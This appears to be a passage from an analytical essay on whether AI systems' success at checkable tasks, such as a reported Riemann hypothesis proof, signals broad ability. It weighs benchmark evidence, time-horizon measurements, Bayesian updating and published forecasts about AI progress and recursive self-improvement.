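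Suppose a system answers 95% of questions at level 3 of quantitative reasoning, 80% at level 4 and 50% at level 5. Its quantitative ability is then 5, the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it answers only 50% of level 3 questions about other people's thoughts, its ability there is 3. A new task that needs level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in understanding people is probably within its reach. A task that needs level 1 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in understanding people probably isn't, although the average demand is the same. To measure one ability, the evaluator has to use questions whose other demands are no higher than the one being tested, since a failure might otherwise be due to one of those.

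With this method, researchers can predict results on an unfamiliar task from what the task requires, without relying on its subject or prestige. But the method only covers demands that somebody has written a rubric for. It also needs many questions that someone can mark right or wrong, which are hard to find for open-ended work.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, so it is a natural place to look for transfer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. One problem required finding a published calculation set in five-dimensional spacetime, reworking it for four dimensions and solving the resulting equations numerically. This took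 an author of the original paper about a day.

The researchers tested agents, which are language models that can search the web and run programs. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, solved 49 of the 50 problems without any hints, for an average of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The other three agents solved 34, 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the problems only once, so the scores depend a little on chance. If the problems were a random sample, 49 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

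This is impressive evidence of breadth within technical work. The problems ranged from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. The agents also had no equivalent of Lean to confirm that an answer was correct. They could check parts of their work with programs, but had to decide for themselves when to stop.

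Markers need to be careful with systems this strong. The researchers first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but on closer examination the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also found broken evaluations when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks. If a system scores 90%, the missing 10% may therefore reflect errors in the answer key rather than in the system's answers.

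The problems were original only in a limited sense. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Many contributors made a problem by changing the conditions in one of their own recent papers. Without web access, Astra and Opus still solved 46 problems each, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. A person who could do this in so many specialties would be very learned, and we would expect other talents too, but a language model's training starts with a wide range of text.

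No agent solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The solution involved some play on the wording of the question. The researchers kept the problem because scientists sometimes have to work out what lies behind slightly imprecise data, bending some rules on the way. One failure on an awkward question is very weak evidence, but it is in the expected direction.

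Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on two kinds of physics problem. On 63 problems that required deriving published results, whole-problem accuracy ranged from 49% to 68%. On another 43 that required working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change, it ranged from 19% to 74%. The best score was higher on the changed problems, so at least one model could handle unfamiliar conditions. With tools, four of the models completed more of these problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The five models scored lower than Astra, but that doesn't necessarily mean the physics was harder, because *PHYRD* marks the steps of a derivation and *TheoPhysEval* marks only the final answer.

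Even perfect calculation would cover only part of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first construct a theory, then ask a good question about it, then turn the question into a calculation. When a problem is too hard, good researchers also look for a simpler one that is equally interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are not good at this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The team admits that it can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. But the impressions are consistent with a gap that the paper finds puzzling. By October 2026, AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics.

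### What a time horizon measures

Programming tasks are a step further from proof, and the time people need to complete them varies enormously. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses that time to measure what the systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

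To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 0.7 and the agent's 50% horizon is two hours. On this curve, it has a 33% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

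This is the same idea as a demand scale, with human time in place of the 18 rubrics. Everyone understands hours, which may be why people so often misread the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common mistakes. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. So even among tasks of similar length in the same field, success on one is a poor guide to success on the next.

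The human times come from people new to the task, like a new contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. It would also be wrong to give Claude a time horizon of 167 years because the Riemann hypothesis was open for that long.

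Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, or an eightfold increase in a year. By May 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

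### How much weight the hours can bear

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the formula's log₂ t, where t is the human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes them two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

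The flexible curve was better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures the researchers tried. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the correction matters more for estimating past progress than for estimating current ability.

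Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into time, and after rescaling, the results almost exactly matched METR's plot. That plot may therefore be a good record of the systems' relative abilities, even where the hours should not be taken literally. The relation may not stay nearly straight for tasks of weeks or months, and the usual method could not detect a bend.

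The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also affect the doubling time.

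The time a task takes a person predicts AI success better in some fields than in others, and this is the larger difficulty for judging general ability. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat its analysis on video understanding, where the correlation was low, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields an AI may fail at something that takes a person five minutes and succeed at something that takes a day. We can still measure its ability in these fields, but not in hours of human time. Nguyen and Fithian think the best measure for robotics may also be something other than human time.

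### Tasks that depend on judgement

METR's November update included tasks chosen because they require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

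Designing an evaluation is a particularly good test of whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends to distant tasks. It requires technical knowledge that language models have in abundance, but the designer must also decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the measurement could go wrong. No program can confirm that the result is useful. If models that do well on long programming tasks still fail at designing evaluations, the cause is probably not a lack of computing knowledge.

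The strength of this evidence depends on how often people succeed at the same task. Suppose METR's staff would find only one in ten evaluations proposed by human researchers useful. A model as good as those researchers would have a 35% chance of producing no useful evaluation in ten attempts. If half of the human proposals were useful, that chance would be about one in a thousand. A pass mark can also hide progress, because proposals might improve a great deal before any is good enough to use.

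The philosophy task has the advantage of comparing models directly with people. But no proof checker exists for philosophical arguments, so a model's score probably reflects in part how closely it agrees with human opinion. Such agreement is reasonable to want from an assistant, but it is less clear that it measures how well the model reasons about philosophy. A model could in principle lose points for disagreeing with the experts where the experts are wrong, as happened in physics.

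Results on real software show a similar difference between passing a test and being useful. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet programming problems from real projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers reviewed some of the attempts by hand and found none good enough to use as it stood. In March 2026 METR found that when code changes by more recent agents passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, maintainers would still reject roughly half of them. The increase from none usable to roughly half isn't a measured trend, because the problems and the selection of attempts were different.

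### Research work inside OpenAI

Tests like METR's use tasks invented for the purpose, but OpenAI has published data on work that its own researchers wanted done. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the first of its two reports, says that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents were writing code, monitoring training runs and solving technical problems. One team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few people came.

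High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This may be because agents are bad at planning, but it may also be because plans are much shorter than programs or because people prefer to make the decisions themselves. OpenAI said its staff still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents by then completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

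The last two figures show that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be hard for current agents, so they don't fit a simple division between checkable and open-ended work. A program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Perhaps agents had trouble writing it because new code has to fit into a huge existing system, or because nobody had written adequate tests.

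The September report describes the method's limits. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the length of a task was an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. The success rates leave out every case where the outcome was uncertain. If those cases are mostly failures that nobody noticed, the true rate is lower. For instance, if 46 of 100 judged tasks succeeded and so did 5 of another 30 uncertain ones, the rate would be 39% instead of 46%. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so a success rate that includes tasks with interventions can't be compared with one that excludes them.

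Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably pick ones they expect an agent to manage, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, and OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Harder tasks lower the success rate and could make progress look slower than it is.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal data with horizons estimated from benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as one from Google. His estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

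Agents succeed 80% of the time only when tasks are as short as 12 minutes, yet they complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The figures may not cover exactly the same period, but they are compatible if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Real requests fail for many reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing information or an unclear goal, and some may be impossible. If an agent succeeds at 88% of feasible one-hour tasks but one in ten requests is impossible, it will complete 79% of all one-hour requests. Its measured 80% horizon will be less than an hour, although its horizon on feasible tasks is more than an hour.

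The other side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. He did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. The 26.7-hour horizon also exceeds 16 hours, the longest horizon for which METR trusted its tasks. The ratio of 33 could therefore be wrong by a large factor. These problems still seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, and METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

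### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they are concerned that most attempts to measure progress towards self-improving AI use tasks with easily verified results, and so miss whatever is not improving. In their first evaluation, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

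If they are right, the Riemann proof is evidence about only one side of the gap, and we will learn less and less about the other side from further successes in mathematics. A plausible cause of the gap is that training by reward works best where a program can check the result. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures accelerated at about the time companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

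The rejected papers show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings tentative and mentions plans for a larger sample and newer models. Rejection is also a coarse measure, because good conferences reject most papers by people. It would help to know how far short these papers fell.

Alternatively, open-ended ability may be improving just as fast but have started from further behind. Suppose an AI system's horizon is 16 hours on checkable tasks and one hour on open-ended tasks, and both double every four months. A year later they are 128 hours and 8 hours. The difference has grown eightfold, from 15 hours to 120, but the ratio is still 16, and open-ended work is still 16 months behind. People who expect AI to do everything soon could cite these numbers, and so could people who think the gap is widening.

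If the open-ended horizon instead doubled every eight months, it would reach only 2.8 hours after a year. The ratio would rise to 45 and the delay to 22 months. This is the kind of growth that matters for forecasting, because the delay gets longer as AI advances.

Some evidence supports a constant lag. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. However, calculating a horizon requires marking each attempt as a success or a failure, so the comparison probably omits the work that is hardest to check. Naam reports evidence against a constant lag, as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But four months is a short time, and the change in what researchers delegate could explain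 part of the slowdown.

Part of the gap may also come from how people measure the two kinds of task. Automatic tests accept some programs that a maintainer would reject, which makes performance on checkable tasks look better than it is. Human judges may be stricter with an AI's open-ended work than with a colleague's first draft, which would make its performance there look worse than it is. Both errors widen the gap, but they can hardly account for all of it, because an evaluation that nobody wants to use is a real failure for the person who asked for it.

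### Observations that would tell these apart

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Observation | If the gap is growing | If it is a constant lag | If it is a fault of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later models attempt the same open-ended tasks | They fall further behind their progress on checkable tasks | They reach each level after about the same delay | The result depends heavily on who marks the work and how |
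| Experts mark AI and human work without knowing which is which | AI work falls short by more each year, relative to checkable tasks | AI work falls short now but catches up on schedule | Much of the difference disappears |
| Experts re-mark work that passed automatic tests | Most of it is still good | Most of it is still good | They reject a large share |

The most useful of these is to repeat the same open-ended tasks with successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The standard also has to stay the same, but reviewers' expectations tend to rise as AI gets better, so each round should include some of the earlier papers and some written by people. Otherwise, if a model improved as much as the reviewers' standards rose, it would appear to have made no progress. The new tasks must also stay out of the models' training data, which gets harder with each round.

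The score should have many levels. If METR's researchers rated each AI-designed evaluation from 0 to 10, they could see the average rise from 2 to 5 even if none was yet good enough to use. They could rate proposals by human researchers on the same scale to show how far the models' proposals still fell short of them.

A sharper test would keep the subject fixed and change only how easy the result is to check. For example, the physicists who supplied problems for *TheoPhysEval* could each describe ten possible calculations and later carry out several of them. An agent would solve some of the problems and also predict which of the ten calculations would matter. Both tasks need the same physics, but a computer can mark the solutions at once, while the predictions can't be marked until the physicists know what they learned. If models that solve nearly all the problems predict no better than chance,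 and several later generations do no better, neither a lack of knowledge nor a short lag could explain the gap.

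## Revising a forecast after a success

Suppose that in early November 2026 someone thought AI systems were probably strong only at checkable tasks, and then heard about the Riemann proof. The news is a reason to think broad ability is more likely than they had thought. How much more likely depends on how probable such a proof would have been if AI systems were strong only at checkable tasks.

### How far one success should move a belief

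Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Call a system's ability broad if it extends to open-ended tasks, and confined if it stops at checkable ones. Then

odds of broad after the success = odds before × P(success | broad) / P(success | confined).

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. If the success was equally likely with or without broad ability, the ratio is 1, and the forecaster should consider broad ability as likely as before, however surprising the success was.

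The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 30% chance that ability is broad, which is odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the success had a 60% chance if ability is broad and a 30% chance if it is confined. The success was therefore twice as likely if ability is broad, so the odds double to 6 to 7, or 46%. Later the same system fails at a set of open-ended tasks. That failure had a 20% chance if ability is broad and an 80% chance if it is confined, so the odds fall to a quarter of what they were, and the probability drops to about 18%. This is lower than her original 30% because the failure was stronger evidence against broad ability than the success was for it.

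The table varies one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Before | After the success | After the later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Start at 10% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| Start at 60% | 60% | 75% | 43% |
| Success has a 55% chance if confined | 30% | 32% | 10% |
| Success has a 10% chance if confined | 30% | 72% | 39% |
| Failure has a 60% chance even if broad | 30% | 46% | 39% |

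People who disagree about what a proof means often agree about how impressive it is, but disagree about how likely a system with confined ability was to produce it. Nobody knows the right ratio for the Riemann proof between the chance of success if ability is general and the chance if it is confined. Developers can train models best where a program checks the answers, so even systems with confined ability were likely to prove famous theorems eventually, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Someone who thinks the proof needed the kind of new ideas that open-ended work also needs will choose a higher ratio.

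Each further theorem should hardly change the forecast, because the successes are not independent. Once we know that AI can prove hard theorems, the next proof is about as likely whether ability is broad or confined. Doubling the odds again for each theorem would wrongly treat the successes as independent, and ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024 and turn 30% into 99.8%. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October are very good evidence about mathematics, but as evidence about general ability they count as little more than one success.

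### Pace and breadth

An early success can also mean that progress is faster than people had thought, which is a separate update. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to fast progress and a 30% chance to broad ability, and treats the two as unrelated. She thinks a proof by the end of 2026 is ten times as likely if progress is fast, but only 1.2 times as likely if ability is broad:

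| Possibility | Before | Chance of a proof by the end of 2026 | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and broad | 6% | 60% | 24% |
| Fast and confined | 14% | 50% | 47% |
| Slow and broad | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Slow and confined | 56% | 5% | 19% |

The success surprised her greatly, but nearly all of the surprise was about how fast AI is progressing. Her probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 71%, while her probability of broad ability rises only from 30% to 34%.

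The result changes if she thinks fast progress and broad ability tend to occur together. Suppose she gives broad ability a 50% chance if progress is fast and 25% if it is slow, still 30% overall. Then even if the proof is no more likely with broad ability than without it at either speed, it raises her probability of broad ability to 43%, because it makes fast progress more likely. So part of the argument over the Riemann proof is about whether fast progress in one area tends to lead to progress in others. Chess programs improved for decades without that happening, but language models share far more of their machinery across tasks.

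### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared predictions about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Christiano's early 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 under the contest's time limits, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold medal, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. In July 2025, two companies' models reached a gold-medal score, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

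Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned what Christiano called one bit of credit (a factor of two). If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were so close. A reader objected that trusting Yudkowsky twice as much after one bet would be far too large an update, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had studied the question carefully. The bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, and their broader views of AI were only loosely connected to it.

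Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was less wrong than Christiano's, but it was still not great for something that happened. Both men were well below some other forecasters. One reader put the chance at 30%, and another reported placing bets that lowered a play-money market's probability from 58% to 40%.

Christiano's views have changed a lot since then. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he now sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. One lost bet can't explain a change that large, so most of it must come from what happened afterwards.

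### Forecasts of the Millennium problems

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis look worse. The central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 just before the proof, and Mowshowitz adds that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Forecasters had been moving in the right direction all summer, but too slowly. When a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, forecasters could have predicted the next change and should have made it already.

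A median date also doesn't show how much probability a forecast gives to the next few years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) concerns an AI working independently. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, but the 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Spread evenly over the time remaining until 2030, that would be about 4% for the second half of 2026. A forecaster whose median is nine years away can therefore think an event this year is unlikely but not nearly impossible.

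Mowshowitz describes another forecast, in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window. Claude said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Someone who had said 5% would have earned a hundred times as much credit. When Claude later reviewed the error, it recognized a clue that human forecasters also overlook, which is that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

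Williams reports that superforecasters in the thirteenth wave of a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 10% chance that a further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. This was a better forecast. They made it after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, so they already knew what AI could do. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one miss doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But anyone who had said 50% now deserves five times as much credit on that question.

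*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) introduced the long-running project that includes this survey. The survey's 339 experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that, for 2030, experts gave 20.4% and superforecasters gave 20.5%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

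These numbers are less wrong than they look, because the question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has accepted the solution. The institute requires that a solution be published, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland noticed that a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he put the chance near zero. AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, and he will still be right about 2027. His 2% reflected the institute's procedures as much as his view of AI, so anyone who read it as a judgement of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

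Mayland's reasoning about the mathematics itself was also good. He noted that problems that look extremely hard to people might be relatively easy for a machine, and he gave weight to a public statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that a solution might be a year and a half away. He thought that if he was wrong, he had more likely underestimated progress than overestimated it.

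The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts of 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts in AI and professional forecasters did about equally well overall, so we can't use these results to decide which group's revised forecasts to adopt.

### The jump on P versus NP

After the proof, some people revised their forecasts much further. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who observed that the price of a real-money bet that the P versus NP problem would be resolved before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in a week. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

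That is a likelihood ratio of at least 19. If the Riemann proof were the only news, it would have to be at least 19 times as likely in a world where somebody is about to settle P versus NP as in a world where nobody is. A ratio that high is hard to justify, because the two problems belong to different fields and mathematicians have far less idea of how to attack P versus NP. Traders may also have been reacting to rumours. McKenzie said he had stayed out partly because he had no better private information than other buyers.

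Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low. He also points out that the market's prices are hard to reconcile. The market put the chance of a verified answer in the last 37 days of 2026 at 16%. If the daily chance stayed the same, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, but the market put it at a little over 50%. The daily chance should rise as AI improves, so the price for 2026 was almost certainly too high, or the later ones too low. The Riemann proof is most relevant to forecasts about mathematics, like this one, so forecasts about more distant work deserve even more suspicion.

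### The warning sign named in advance

Yudkowsky argues that people had for decades singled out the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the methods that produced the proof should work on anything with a definite test, including AI research.

The first part is a good answer to anyone who suspects that he chose the sign afterwards. Häggström cites the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But naming a sign in advance doesn't make it reliable. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program would be unbeatable at chess, and he was wrong. A sign's reliability depends on why people chose it. Those who chose the Riemann hypothesis were mostly imagining what a person would need to prove it. They had no way of knowing that developers would train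 language models on millions of checkable problems.

Because those people named the event in advance, it was a fair test of what they believed. But the likelihood ratio depends on how likely the event was if they were mistaken about what a proof requires, and naming it in advance does not establish that.

Häggström discusses the suggestion that if somebody solved the problem sooner than expected, it may have been easier than expected. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepted this and replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may then be easier than expected too. Häggström regards the suggestion as mostly a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. I think it deserves more credit, because a system can succeed on a problem that was easier than it looked without having great ability. Soares's reply also works only if people misjudged both problems for the same reason. If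 the Riemann hypothesis was easier than it looked because a machine can combine the whole of number theory and have a program check each step, then his reply has force wherever AI research offers the same conditions.

### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel claims that it largely does. His argument does not assume that today's systems are broadly able. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. His route to broad ability is indirect:

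1. AI is now extremely good at well-defined problems with measurable results.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems.
3. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers.
4. Their discoveries improve AI in general, so broadly able systems follow, by 2030 at the latest.

For the second step, he points out that persistence and combining neighbouring ideas lead to progress in AI research, as they have in recent mathematics. A researcher he knows thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier than they did. For the fourth step, he notes that the transformer's inventors built it for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. Developers first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models proved useful much more widely.

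If Patel is right, whether the system behind the Riemann proof has broad ability matters less than it seems. A system whose ability is confined to checkable tasks could still lead to broad systems within a few years, if AI research is one of those tasks.

Cindy Wu, one of his critics, doubts the second step. Somebody has to define a measurement before anyone can improve it, and systems can score well on a badly chosen measurement without getting better. She thinks that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is central to the first stage of training. Others are how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a system trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

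The first of these is quick and precise, but it has improved enormously without producing a good video editor. The other two come closer to measuring general ability but are slower or harder to use as a training signal. The relativity test would give a single yes or no after an expensive experiment. So Patel has shown that parts of AI research are as easy to check as he says, but Wu's objection still applies to the parts that involve deciding what to aim for.

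They also disagree about data. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better methods of filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can develop without experts from other fields. This supports Patel's view, but only for the first stage, because developers still pay for specialised data for particular industries later in training.

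Some evidence for the third step is more direct than mathematics. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues reported are evidence against the third step, but the results are compatible, because agents can greatly speed up a laboratory while people still choose the questions. Patel's forecast requires agents to choose the questions too, and we can't tell from the Olympiad result or the Riemann proof whether they will.

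### Erdil's doubt about the feedback loop

Someone can accept that AI will be good at AI research and still expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which came out a week after the Riemann proof. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

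A software-only singularity is a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Better AI systems find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which produces still better systems. For the result to be as dramatic as Kokotajlo expects, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months, the loop has to continue through many tenfold improvements before it runs out. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it will.

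The Riemann proof has little bearing on Erdil's doubt. It shows that AI can solve very hard problems, but not how many large improvements are still possible without more computers or data, or how quickly they get harder to find. Someone could raise their estimate of AI's mathematical ability to the maximum without changing Erdil's 2040 forecast. The weakness of his position is that he gives no positive reason for the loop to stop early. He is mostly declining to bet on something nobody has seen, which is reasonable, but people who declined to bet on a quick proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have given the same reason.

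Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree less than their dates suggest. Raising a probability from 20% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 4, so one fairly strong piece of evidence could bring Erdil to Kokotajlo's position. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated by then, which would be the informative prediction to check.

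### Demoting a task once a machine has done it

Those who think the skill may not extend beyond well-defined problems can reply that they would expect systems with confined ability to achieve successes like the proof. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But many sceptics did not expect these successes. Häggström recalls that in 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who was more sceptical of AI in 2025 than he is now, made a bet over whether it could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

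A forecaster who changes the likelihoods after seeing the result can avoid ever changing their mind. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance that a system's ability is broad, and would have said beforehand that a proof had a 50% chance if ability is broad and 5% if it is confined. The proof should raise their 30% to 81%. If they now decide that the proof had a 45% chance even with confined ability, their estimate rises only to 32%.

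In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written in September after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson (2026) attacks the habit of changing the standard once AI has met it. He says that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. Now that it has happened, he says, people call it unremarkable and name some further feat that would convince them, until AI does that as well. He calls this a "neverending shell game". He proposes imagining that the news was sent back twenty years and asking whether it would have looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He answers that it would, and that nobody may now take back the standard they used to hold.

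People should keep a record of what they said would change their minds, and should change them when it happens. But imagining how people in the past would have reacted to news of a success is a flawed test of what it means, because it shows what they would have believed, which may differ from what they should have believed. Had someone told Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1958 that a machine would beat the world chess champion, they would have concluded that it had reached the core of human intellect. They would have been wrong, because they did not know how such a machine could work.

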